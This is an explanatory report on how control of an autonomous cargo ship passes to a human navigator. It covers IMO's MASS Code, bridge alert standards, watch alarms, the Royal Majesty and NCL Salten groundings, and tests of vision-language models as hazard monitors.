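# Handing control of a ship from an autonomous navigation system to a human navigator when something goes wrong

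## The autonomous navigation system and the people who take over from it

An autonomous navigation system (ANS) can navigate a ship without human intervention under specified conditions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, gives nearly the same definition in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), the first international rule text for such ships. The conditions matter because every ANS has limits of weather, traffic, place and equipment, and a person has to take over when the ship reaches one of them. That person is the navigator, who may be an officer or the master on board, or a qualified remote operator ashore. The transfer is called a handover if the system starts it by calling the navigator, and an intervention if the navigator steps in without a call.

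The industry has largely stopped expecting, at least for now, that designers will remove the need for a human navigator to take over. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects against them, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz, in *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, argue that navigation with no officer in reserve would need an extraordinarily complex system. They favour "constrained autonomy", in which the system handles a defined range of conditions and officers on board handle the rest. One drawback of this division is that the navigator is mostly left with the situations that designers found too hard to automate.

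### What the system does

An ordinary autopilot holds a heading or follows a track, and an officer watches for everything else. An ANS can take over much more of the officer's work. IMO divides that work into four functions.

Voyage planning comes before departure. The ANS may receive a route from people or develop one itself, but the master, who has overall responsibility for the ship, must approve it. Once the ship is under way, the ANS needs situational awareness, so it continuously monitors the ship and its surroundings, analyses what it detects and predicts what will happen next. In B ZERO, a German project, the ANS used radar and AIS, the radio signals by which ships broadcast their identity and position. The partners also fitted cameras and short-range radars to cover the water close to the ship, according to Fraunhofer CML (2023), a research centre that took part. For collision and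 grounding avoidance, the ANS uses this information to alter course or speed in good time, without steering the ship out of one danger and into another. For route execution and monitoring, it keeps the ship within set limits of the approved track and alerts the master when circumstances call for a departure from the plan.

Any one of these functions may be autonomous while people perform the others. Kasimatis, in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, written for the classification society DNV, expects autonomy to arrive function by function. A handover may therefore transfer the whole job of navigating or only part of it, such as collision avoidance, and the navigator has to know which.

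The system and the navigator both have to follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREG. Under IMO's *COLREG* (2026), every vessel must keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" and by all other appropriate means. The system or navigator must assume there is a risk of collision if there is any doubt, or if the compass bearing of an approaching ship hardly changes. Other rules, summarised on IMO's *COLREG* web page, cover ships that overtake, cross or meet head-on, and the duties of the ship that must give way and of the "stand-on" ship, which normally holds its course and speed.

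Officers judge how urgent an encounter is by the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time to closest point of approach (TCPA). CPA is the smallest distance that will separate the two ships, and TCPA is the time until they reach it. Both assume that neither ship changes course or speed, so they must be recalculated if either does. If **r** and **v** are the other ship's position and velocity relative to one's own ship, then TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|², and CPA is the length of **r** + **v** × TCPA. For example, if two ships are six nautical miles apart and heading straight towards each other at 15 knots each, they close at 30 knots and the TCPA is 12 minutes.

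### What a watch officer does

On a conventional ship, all of this falls to the officer in charge of the navigational watch, who acts as the master's representative. IMO's *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, part of the STCW code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, sets out the officer's duties (the details here follow the 2010 text). The officer keeps the watch on the bridge and may not leave until another officer has properly taken over. During the watch, the officer checks course, position and speed at frequent intervals, makes sure someone is always keeping a look-out, and tests the autopilot by hand at least once. The officer must notify the master at once if there is fog, worrying traffic, trouble holding the course, a breakdown of engines or steering, or any doubt, but should not wait for the master if the ship needs immediate action.

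Ships have always had handovers, and the rules for handovers between people are demanding. Relieving officers may not take the watch until their eyes have adjusted to the light. They must check the ship's position, course, speed and draught, the currents and weather, the compass errors, the condition of the equipment and the movements of nearby ships. If the officer on watch is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the relief must wait until the manoeuvre is over.

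A handover from an ANS can reverse that last rule. The system calls because something has gone wrong, so the relief may well arrive in the middle of the hazard. The IMO standards warn about a similar case on ships under automatic steering. They call it "highly dangerous" to let matters reach the point where an officer without assistance has to break off the look-out to take emergency action.

Those checks give the relieving officer situational awareness in the human sense. IMO defines the term as perceiving the surroundings, the condition of the ship's systems, and events in time and space; understanding what they mean; and projecting what comes next. The Code uses the same term for what an ANS should maintain and for what a person should be able to establish before assuming responsibility. Using one term for both is convenient but can mislead, because the system's awareness does not automatically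 pass to the person. An ANS may have an accurate picture of six nearby ships while the navigator knows of none of them. A person who has not been following a process, and so lacks a current picture of it, is out of the loop, even if they are standing at the controls.

### Three places for the navigator to be

How much the navigator has to catch up on depends a good deal on where they are when called to take over. There are three main arrangements.

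The most cautious arrangement puts an officer on the bridge to supervise while the ANS steers. The controls are within reach, and the officer can look out of the window and hear the engines. Ships tend to begin with people close at hand. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that *Marit*, an all-electric vessel built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people on board who could take control in July 2026 because it was awaiting final approval. The weakness of this arrangement is that an officer watching a system that nearly always works has little to do, and may stop following the traffic without noticing. The IMO Code addresses this problem at least in general terms by calling for watchkeeping duties that "maintain operational attentiveness".

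A second possibility is a periodically unmanned bridge, which is left empty while conditions stay within set limits, with an officer on call elsewhere on board. Fraunhofer CML describes the aim of B ZERO as a bridge that can stand empty for up to eight hours under certain conditions, while the officers do other things. A Finnish project worked on a similar idea, which *Towards a Vision of Bridge Zero* defines as a "conditionally and periodically uncrewed bridge". In B ZERO the officer returns either when the watch-free period ends, for example because the ship is coming into heavy traffic or a port, or when an unclear situation arises during that period and the ANS requests help. An officer can prepare for the first case, but the second is much harder to prepare for, because the officer has to get to the bridge, possibly from sleep, and knows nothing of what has happened since leaving it.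 The arrangement also conflicts with the 2010 watchkeeping standards as written, under which "at no time shall the bridge be left unattended".

In the remaining arrangement, the navigator is not on the ship. People operate some or all of the ship's functions from a remote operations centre (ROC). Krogness describes how this would work in SEAMLESS, a research project on such ships. In normal operation, the crew ashore sees only the most critical information about each of several vessels. When a ship meets a difficulty, the centre alerts the crew and reconfigures the screens to give a full view of that ship. If several ships run into trouble together, another remote crew takes responsibility for some of them, which adds a handover between people while the ships are already in trouble.

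The remote operator is the furthest of the three from the ship, but may already be at the controls when the alert comes, while the officer on call is still on the stairs. Once on the bridge, however, the officer on call can look outside. The remote operator sees only what the sensors pick up and the communication link carries, and also depends on that link to work the controls. Operators who divide their attention between several ships follow each one only in outline, which makes them even less aware of its situation.

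Under the IMO Code, every ship has one human master at any given time, who may be on board or in a remote operations centre. If anybody is on board, however, the master should be on board too. A remote operator can therefore be navigating a ship while its master is on board.

### The rules as they stand

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the non-mandatory MASS Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships within chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety of life at sea, with exceptions for high-speed cargo craft and for warships and other government ships in non-commercial service. It does not cover passenger ships. The Code applies to a cargo ship only where the national maritime administration considers compliance with the existing instruments impracticable or insufficient.

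IMO (2026) expects to develop a mandatory version of the rules in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption.

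An experience-building phase comes in between, during which governments and industry are to collect evidence from real operations. The committee agreed to this phase in May, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how it would run, so the phase still has no framework in early December 2026. The committee left the framework to its next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists for 14 to 18 December.

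Much of what bears on handovers has been left to the experience-building phase. Saudi Arabia had proposed that the Code deal with human-automation interaction, but the committee preferred to consider this in that phase. Detailed guidance on training and certifying onboard and remote crews is due then too, with mandatory standards to follow later, though IMO gives no date for them. Meanwhile, as Kasimatis explains, flag states and the classification societies they authorise will go on approving projects case by case. The Code is good evidence of what regulators believe a safe handover requires, but it doesn't show that anyone has achieved one.

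### What has to be true for a handover to work

The safety case for many of these ships includes, somewhere, the thought that if the system cannot cope a human will take over. Stated in full, the thought has five premises:

Premise 1: The system recognises the abnormal condition.

Premise 2: The call reaches the navigator.

Premise 3: The navigator understands the situation in time to act.

Premise 4: The navigator then acts at least as well as the system would have.

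Premise 5: The navigator really has control of the ship.

Conclusion: The handover protects the ship.

Under the IMO Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within the conditions it was designed for, and alert management should provide the means to draw people's attention. The Code also states that the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility, and should always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". The means of overriding an autonomous navigation system should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and immediate in effect.

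An engineer can build some of these, such as an independent override, and a surveyor can inspect them. But the provision that people should always be able and prepared amounts to a claim about human performance, and writing it into a code does not make it true. The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook, because people tend to assume that a human in control is the safe outcome. A handover can add to the danger, since a navigator who takes over late and misreads the traffic may do worse than a system working somewhat beyond its limits.

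The premises also all have to hold on the same occasion. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds 95 times in 100, given that the ones before it have held. All five then hold 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77 times in 100. If each holds 99 times in 100, all five hold about 95 times in 100. So components that are each fairly reliable can still make a rather poor safeguard together. It also isn't safe to multiply success rates from separate tests, because one cause can make several premises fail at once. Thick fog may degrade the cameras the system relies on and also hide the traffic from the officer who runs up to the bridge. With a remote operator, the loss of a single communication link can stop the alert, the picture and the controls together.

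## What counts as an abnormal condition, and whether the system can recognise it

A handover begins when the ANS detects that something is wrong. The problem could be a worn part, a failed sensor, fog or a ship about to run aground, and not all of these require calling a navigator. IMO has separate terms for these problems, but the terms sound alike, so it helps to use one ship as an example for all of them.

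### One ship, from a worn bearing to an unsafe state

Suppose a coastal cargo ship is sailing under an ANS while the officer on call rests in a cabin. The ship has two radars, a set of cameras and AIS. Its designers have set limits for autonomous operation (the numbers are illustrative). The cameras need visibility of at least two nautical miles. The ship may continue autonomously with up to twelve other ships within six miles if all its equipment is working, but only five if it has one radar and no usable cameras. IMO's template for such limits suggests the same kind of traffic count but leaves the number as "X".

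A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an item to fail. For example, a bearing in the motor that turns one of a ship's two radar antennas may start to wear while the radar still works. If the bearing then seizes and the radar picture freezes, the radar has suffered a failure, which is the loss of the ability to perform a specified function. The autonomous navigation system can still avoid collisions using the other radar, but the ship no longer has a spare. It is now in a degraded state, a departure from normal condition that could lead to a fallback state but leaves the ship within its operational envelope.

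Then fog reduces visibility to one mile. Nothing else has broken, but the cameras are now outside their operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which their designers meant them to work. A monitor that checks only for faults will miss this. The ship is still within its operational envelope (OE), the stated capabilities and limits of the entire ship under autonomous or remote operation, because the designers allowed for operation with only one radar and no cameras.

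The ship meets seven others off a headland. This takes it outside its operational envelope (OE), although it could have handled the same seven ships that morning. It should now enter a fallback state, which its designers defined in advance for this purpose. If it doesn't, it is in an unsafe state, meaning that it is outside the envelope, not in a fallback state, and may cause an accident unless someone intervenes.

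The example shows that the envelope's limits vary with conditions, since how much traffic the ship can handle depends on the fog, and how much fog it can handle depends on the radars. IMO asks that the record accompanying a ship's certificate show any differences in the limits between normal and degraded states. Even with only three types of sensor that each either work or don't, three bands of visibility and three of traffic, there are 2³ × 3 × 3 = 72 cases, and someone has to decide for each one whether the ship may continue.

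IMO's terms also overlap rather awkwardly. "Normal operation" means any operation within the OE, so the ship with one radar in thick fog is in normal operation and in a degraded state at the same time. A screen that showed "normal" at that moment would badly mislead the officer, even though it would be correct under the Code.

The ANS should probably call the officer when the fog starts to close in, before visibility reaches two miles. From then on, the ship stays within its envelope only while the traffic count is low enough, and traffic is the hardest of the three conditions to predict. The worn bearing needs only a maintenance message. The dead radar deserves an alert, and IMO gives loss of redundancy as an example of when to raise one, but the officer has no reason yet to take the controls. By the time the seventh ship comes within six miles, it is too late for an orderly handover, because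 the ship is by definition already in conditions where it can't safely continue. IMO's examples support calling the officer early, since they include a critical system that "exceeds or is about to exceed" its ODD. However, they describe when to raise an alert, not necessarily when to request a takeover, so the designer still has to choose the moment.

### Exits the ship can see coming

Some departures from the envelope are planned. If an ANS is not allowed to navigate in shallow water, the voyage plan shows where the shallow water begins. At 12 knots, a boundary 36 miles ahead is three hours away, so the ANS can call the officer well in advance, and the officer can arrange to be rested and awake.

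A cluster of ships gives much less warning. If the ANS tracks ships out to 12 miles and they are closing at 30 knots, it has 12 minutes from first detecting them until they enter the six-mile circle. A ship that turns unexpectedly, or a small boat without AIS, may cut that to almost nothing. A sudden sensor failure gives no warning. Fog falls somewhere in between, because forecasts help but are often wrong about the hour it will set in.

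Designers can make more exits predictable, for example by ending the unmanned period before every busy crossing. But even a planned exit happens on schedule only if the ship is where the ANS has calculated it to be. If the calculated position is wrong, the ship can reach charted shallows unexpectedly.

Conditions also differ in how directly a system can detect them. An instrument can measure the wind and compare it with a limit, and a data stream that stops is a fairly plain sign of a lost sensor. To recognise an unusual vessel, a flag signal or a fire on a nearby quay, the system has to interpret what its sensors pick up. The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, where the fault was a lost satellite signal, is good evidence that conditions needing little interpretation can be difficult too.

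### The *Royal Majesty*: a handover that never began

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At about 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal some 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship had no ANS in the modern sense, and officers stood watch throughout, but its autopilot did one of the jobs of an ANS by keeping the ship on a programmed track and correcting for wind and current. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

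About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. From then on, nothing corrected for the wind and sea, which pushed the ship steadily west.

The receiver detected the loss of satellite signal. It chirped for one second, displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen, marked its data as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot came from a different manufacturer, whose designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank positions or stop sending. This receiver instead kept sending estimated positions with a changed status code. The autopilot was not programmed to read that code, so it treated the estimates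 as satellite fixes and kept steering by them.

As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the cable had come loose, the GPS position also came from dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log. The two positions were wrong but agreed almost perfectly, and a comparison of this kind cannot detect an error that both positions share.

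The ship drifted 17 miles in roughly 33½ hours, or about half a mile an hour on average. At that rate, an independent check would have shown the ship passing the 200-metre limit after about 13 minutes. The ship carried an independent source, a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position when the officers looked at it after the grounding. But the autopilot took positions from one receiver at a time and could not compare the two. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise lines' trade association, describes the result as a single-point, "silent" failure. It recommends independent position sources, automatic comparison between them, and a systematic analysis of how each component could fail and what would follow.

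The depth alarm might still have saved the ship. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. The NTSB found it set to zero, as the crew did in port to stop it sounding constantly. Set to three metres, it could have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

The officers also had chances to step in without being called. They plotted the ship's position every hour, but from the same GPS receiver. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar at about the expected time and place, and assumed it was the one marking the entrance to the traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, well to the west. On the next watch, lookouts reported red lights to the second officer, who took no action. About an hour later he told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not. A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer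 again did nothing. The NTSB blames the design of the equipment, the company's training and the officers' overreliance on the automation, and that seems fair.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) sorts autonomous ship operation into five scenarios. The system detects the problem in three of them, which differ in whether it proposes a solution and whether the operator accepts it. In another, only the operator detects the problem. The last is a missed or latent hazard. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had everything they needed to notice the problem themselves, but still missed the hazard. On a periodically unmanned bridge, no lookouts would have been there to report the lights.

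A competent engineer today would make the autopilot read the status code, but the general problem remains. Each device on the *Royal Majesty* did roughly what its designers intended, and the error arose from how they interacted. IMO calls this kind of event a systemic failure, which comes from a system's structure and unforeseen interactions as well as from a broken part. One component may therefore recognise an abnormal condition while the system as a whole does not.

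### How many calls are real

An independent check of GPS against Loran-C would have needed an alarm limit that allowed for normal differences between them. The ship's navigator testified that the two positions normally differed by half a mile to a mile in the open sea near Bermuda, and by about 500 metres closer to the United States. A 200-metre limit would therefore have set off the alarm for much of an ordinary voyage. A one-mile limit would have avoided most of these false alarms, and at the average rate of drift the error would have reached it in about two hours, leaving more than 30 hours to correct it. A loose limit would have worked because the danger grew slowly. When traffic is converging, there are only minutes to respond, so the designer must set the limit closer to ordinary variation and accept more false alarms.

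The number of false calls can be surprisingly large even for a good monitor. Let *p* be the chance of a real abnormality in any hour, *d* the share of abnormalities that the monitor detects, and *f* the chance of a false call in an hour when nothing is wrong. The share of calls that are real is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose one real abnormality occurs per 1,000 hours, the monitor detects 99% of them, and the false-call rate is 1% per hour. In 1,000 hours the monitor will make 0.99 real calls on average and 9.99 false ones, so only about 9% of calls are real. The table shows what happens over 10,000 hours, with ten real abnormalities, if the designer changes the monitor.

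| Detection | False-call rate per hour | False calls | Abnormalities missed | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

A designer can move from the first row to the second by raising the threshold, which gives far fewer false calls but ten times as many missed abnormalities. Getting to the third or fourth row takes a better monitor, with better sensors or more independent ones. Better detection alone hardly helps, because even if the monitor in the first row caught every abnormality, only 9.1% of its calls would be real. For nine calls in ten to be real, the monitor can make only about one false call per 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of continuous sailing.

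At 9%, the workload is modest. If the bridge is empty for eight hours a day, the officer gets a false call about every twelve days. A remote operator responsible for ten ships would get one about every ten hours, which is more annoying but still bearable. The main problem is loss of trust. After ten false calls, an officer will reasonably expect the next one to be false too, and may come to the bridge more slowly or look less carefully.

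A more sensitive monitor can therefore be worse overall. Suppose officers respond promptly to 80% of calls from the monitor in the first row and 95% of calls from the one in the second. They would then deal promptly with 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%, of real abnormalities using the first monitor, and 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, using the second. The response rates are guesses, but a designer who looks only at the detection rate will miss the problem.

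It is also unclear what counts as a false call. If the ANS calls the officer because fog is closing in, and traffic then stays light, the call was justified, but a tired officer may not remember it that way. Calling early gives the officer more time to respond but leads to more calls that seem pointless afterwards.

With the monitor in the first row, the chance that an abnormality is present during a silent hour is only about 1 in 100,000, so people have good reason to trust its silence, and they stop checking for themselves. But the figure assumes that the monitor is working and that its inputs are sound. Before the *Royal Majesty* accident, interference with the ship's GPS signal had usually set off the loud position alarm, and the officers seem to have come to treat that alarm as the sign of a bad signal. On the accident voyage, the alarm did not sound. The NTSB calls this a "primary/backup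 inversion", in which people rely on the backup warning and stop looking at the main indicator, here the letters on the receiver's screen.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

A designer can set numerical limits for position error, wind and traffic, but not for the meaning of a diver's flag. The blue and white flag means that people may be under the water nearby, but a conventional collision-avoidance system may register only a small object to pass at the usual distance. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested whether vision-language models, AI models trained on images and text, can interpret such signals.

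One design has two stages, because the models that are best at interpreting a scene are too slow and costly to run continuously. A faster monitor checks the camera images, and a slower model runs only when the monitor detects something unusual. The slower model then examines the scene and chooses a cautious manoeuvre for the ship to follow until a person takes over.

The fast monitor compares each image with 1,000 ordinary scenes, so it does not need a list of hazards. A vision-language model describes the image in one sentence, and a second model turns the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor compares this vector with those of the ordinary scenes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest similarity. The monitor raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold, which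 Christensen and colleagues set so that about 95% of ordinary scenes would pass.

The monitor caught all ten hazards in the test, such as a dock on fire and floating containers, and wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. This is encouraging for a first attempt, but the hazards were synthetic, and a perfect score on ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 70%. The false alarms are the bigger problem. The monitor processes an image every one or two seconds, so a 4% rate would produce between 72 and 144 false flags an hour if the images were independent. Consecutive images at sea are similar, however, and a designer could require several flags in a row before calling anyone. Even so, the false alarm rate would have to fall enormously to reach the 1% *per hour* used in the calculation above, which already left most calls false.

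For the slower stage, Christensen and colleagues used 40 harbour scenes from the camera of a five-metre research vessel, ten for each of four hazards. The scenes with diver's flags and people overboard were real, but the researchers used an AI image editor to add the fires and warning signs to real photographs. Each model's answer had to include the hazard, why it mattered and what to do. The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to grade the answers against ones written by people, and naming the hazard counted for half the score.

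The best model, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.87 out of 1 but took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 did nearly as well, scoring 0.83 in under six seconds, which might be fast enough to be useful in a handover. The grader came from the same company as the top-scoring models, which is a slight worry, although it did not see which company's model had written each answer.

Scores differed greatly between hazards, which the averages don't show. The worst-scoring quarter of all answers included 64% of those about diver's flags and 30% of those about people overboard, but only 12% of those about signs and 1% of those about fires. The models often mistook the flag or the person for a buoy or clutter. They did best on large, obvious hazards that had been artificially added, and worst on small real ones, where a mistake could kill someone. The models date from 2025 and newer ones probably do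 better, though no model can identify a swimmer who takes up too few pixels.

Recognising a hazard is also easier than knowing what to do about it. When the models had to pick one of up to 15 marked paths or hold position, the best model chose acceptably, according to human raters, in 68% of scenes. Holding position every time would have been acceptable in 45%.

All 40 scenes contained a hazard, so these scores do not measure how often the models would find danger in an ordinary harbour. The full sequence from alert to manual control worked in five runs with a real vessel, but those runs did not test recognition either, because a person raised the alert each time.

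An ANS that relies on machine learning poses a deeper difficulty. Christensen and colleagues point out that the conditions a learned model can handle are implicit in its training data, so its designers can't simply list them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) addresses the related problem of deriving such conditions from data. If designers can't state where a model stops being reliable, they can't fully meet IMO's provision that a system should detect when it has left its ODD. For now, the cautious course is to keep ships that use these systems away from waters where divers, swimmers and other small hazards are common, or to keep a person on look-out there.

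## Alerts and how they reach the navigator

Once an ANS has recognised an abnormal condition, it has to get somebody's attention. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver's brief chirp and small letters did not do this.

IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), the international standard for bridge alerts, describes alerts as announcing abnormal situations and conditions that require attention. The equipment keeps signalling all but the mildest alerts until somebody responds or the condition ends. An indication only displays information, such as the ship's speed or the letters "DR" on the receiver, and nothing further happens if nobody looks at it.

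A takeover request is an alert that calls a navigator to take control. Many alerts, such as one for the loss of a spare radar, are not takeover requests. The 2010 standard has no separate category for takeover requests, and it was written when the people on the bridge were already in control of the ship. Under it, officers acknowledge an alert to confirm that they have noticed it. On a ship with an ANS, the same button press could also mean that the officer accepts control. If the ANS treats every acknowledgement as acceptance, it may stop steering before anyone else has started, so accepting control needs a separate action.

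### The four priorities

The Bridge Alert Management (BAM) standard is meant to give alerts from many manufacturers' devices one set of priorities and signals, and to cut unnecessary noise. IMO recommends it for central alert systems installed since 1 July 2014.

| Priority | What it means | Signal at first | Signal after acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life, the ship or its machinery; people must act at once | Set by a separate IMO code | Set by the same code |
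| Alarm | The bridge team must attend and act immediately | Flashing display and continuing sound | Steady display, no sound |
| Warning | The team must attend immediately but need not act yet | Flashing display and brief sound | Steady display, no sound |
| Caution | The condition needs more than ordinary attention | Steady display | Needs no acknowledgement |

A separate code, the Code on Alerts and Indicators, specifies the emergency alarms. The BAM standard refers to its 2009 edition, although a 2025 edition now exists.

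When a collision alarm starts, the display flashes, the sound continues, and a message identifies the condition in enough detail for the team to deal with it. The officer may silence the sound briefly to think or use the radio. If the officer has not acknowledged the alarm within 30 seconds, the sound starts again, unless the standard for that equipment sets another time. Once the officer acknowledges the alarm, the display stays lit until the danger has passed. If the danger passes before anyone responds, the sound stops by itself.

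A warning sounds only briefly, and its sound must be clearly distinct from an alarm's. If nobody acknowledges it, the equipment must repeat it as a warning or raise it to an alarm within five minutes. The general standard allows either, but raising it to an alarm is the only sensible choice on a ship whose officer may be off the bridge. If the ANS warns that fog is closing in while the officer is asleep, repetition produces only another short sound every five minutes, and the officer could sleep through all of them. At 12 knots, the ship covers a mile between warnings.

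The alert for a planned handover three hours away can reasonably start as a warning. A takeover request that needs an answer now is an alarm under IMO's criteria, because it calls for immediate attention and action. The limits of 30 seconds and five minutes apply to the equipment, and the standard sets no deadline for a person to respond.

### Where the alert sounds

IMO also sorts alerts by where people can deal with them. Category A includes alerts about a danger of collision or grounding. An officer needs the radar picture or the chart as well as the text to judge these, so they sound only at the station that provides the relevant function, which brings the officer to the right screen. The text is enough for category B alerts, so the officer can acknowledge them at a central display. Nobody can acknowledge category C alerts, which include some from the engine, on the bridge, but the bridge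 team sees whether someone elsewhere is handling them.

The central display lists all alerts, singly or in groups. It must have room for at least 20 recent ones and show clearly if there are more. It sorts them by priority, highest first, and within each priority lists them in the order they occurred. The officer can temporarily silence all alerts with one press but must acknowledge alarms and warnings one at a time. This seems right, since the silence is only temporary, but everyone else will take an acknowledgement to mean that somebody has seen the problem.

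A designer can shorten the list by aggregation, combining several alerts into one line. The alerts must all have the same priority. If IMO requires them on the bridge, they must also be of the same kind and appear individually at their own stations. Generally, nobody can acknowledge the combined line, and each new alert that joins it triggers it again.

These arrangements work reasonably well for people on the bridge. But a collision alarm belongs to category A, and when a periodically unmanned bridge is empty, nobody is at the collision-avoidance station. A ship could comply fully with the 2010 standard and still sound its most important alarm where nobody is present. The ANS therefore needs a way to call people elsewhere on board. Many ships already carry a device that can do this, though for a different purpose.

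### The watch alarm

A bridge navigational watch alarm checks that the officer on watch is still responsive. Ordinary alerts start when equipment detects a problem, but this one starts when the officer has done nothing for too long. Under the device's own IMO performance standard, resolution MSC.128(75) of 2002, it stays quiet for an interval of 3 to 12 minutes, which the officer restarts by pressing a button or, on some ships, by using the bridge equipment. If the officer does not restart it, the alarm goes through these stages:

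| Stage | With a 3-minute interval | With a 12-minute interval | Distance covered at 16 knots (12-minute interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min | 3.2 miles |
| Sound on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s | 3.3 miles |
| Sound where the master or a back-up officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s | 3.3 miles |
| Sound where other crew are | 5 min | 14 min | 3.7 miles |

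On larger ships the last stage may come up to 90 seconds later, to give the back-up officer time to reach the bridge.

The grounding of the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* shows what can happen without this alarm. The ship ran ashore at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway, on 22 May 2025, at 05:06 according to NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026), and stopped on the lawn of a house. It had failed to alter course in the fjord and continued at about 16 knots, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). The second officer, who was on watch, admitted falling asleep but said that no alarm had sounded. An inspection by the Norwegian Maritime Authority confirmed that the watch alarm had been off.

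These findings come from that inspection and from a criminal case. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) investigates accidents at sea, but neither its *Published reports* nor its *Current investigations* listed the *NCL Salten* earlier in 2026. The case is therefore stronger evidence about who broke a rule than about why the bridge and its procedures made the rule so easy to break.

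The master had not switched the alarm on when the ship left Averøy, and at midnight he went off watch with the key, so nobody else could switch it on. The court gave him a 30-day suspended sentence (Levold, 2026, *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*). The court found him inattentive but not consciously careless. He said that a problem with the cargo and the ship's draught had occupied him during the change of watch and he forgot (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*). Prosecutors have also charged the second officer, who still denied criminal guilt in August 2026.

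A spokesperson for the Maritime Authority said the accident might never have happened with the alarm on. The master's lawyer replied in court that the ship might have grounded anyway because of its speed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. By a rough calculation from the table, if the officer had last reset the alarm at 04:50, it would have sounded on the bridge just after 05:02 even on the longest setting, when the ship still had nearly four minutes and about a mile to run. A second person would have heard it 15 seconds later. The lawyer's argument is plausible only if the officer fell asleep in roughly the last quarter of an hour before the grounding, or if neither he nor anyone else could have responded in the few minutes after the alarm sounded.

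The safeguard against one person's inattention therefore relied on someone else paying attention during a busy watch change. An ANS's call to its navigator could have the same weakness if someone has to remember to arm it. A safer design would arm the call automatically with autonomous mode, and would not let that mode start until the officer on call had answered a test call.

The watch alarm doesn't suit an unmanned bridge, where it would go off every few minutes because nobody is there to reset it, but its escalation is worth copying. If the officer on call doesn't answer, the system should automatically call the master and then others.

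Another way to keep a navigator awake is to give them something to do. In 2020 the skipper of the Norwegian fishing vessel *Stian-Andre* fell asleep on the way into port while an automatic system steered a preset route, leaving him nothing to do. The vessel hit a fish farm and later sank at the quay. NSIA's *Report on the foundering of fishing vessel Stian-Andre* (2021) concludes that steering by hand near port would have helped keep him awake. That seems sensible for a navigator already on the bridge, but it gives up some of the automation and doesn't help when the officer is in bed.

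### What the MASS Code adds

Chapter 13 of the MASS Code extends alert management to ships under autonomous or remote operation. It adopts the basic principles of BAM, including the rule that one situation should produce no more than one alert "if practicable". The qualification matters because the alert system must detect that thirty symptoms share one cause before it can report them as one situation.

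IMO also wants each alert to give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. "Radar 2 failed" is not enough by itself. Adding "in visibility under two miles, autonomous operation is limited to five ships nearby" brings the alert much closer, because the officer can compare these limits with the forecast and the traffic.

Only the operator in charge of the task should be able to silence or acknowledge an alert, and only from the station they are using. Other stations may display the alert for information, and all relevant stations should show what the operator does with it. In a remote operations centre, this prevents someone at the next desk from silencing an alarm for a ship they are not navigating. However, if the operator in charge has fallen ill or left the desk, nobody can handle the alert.

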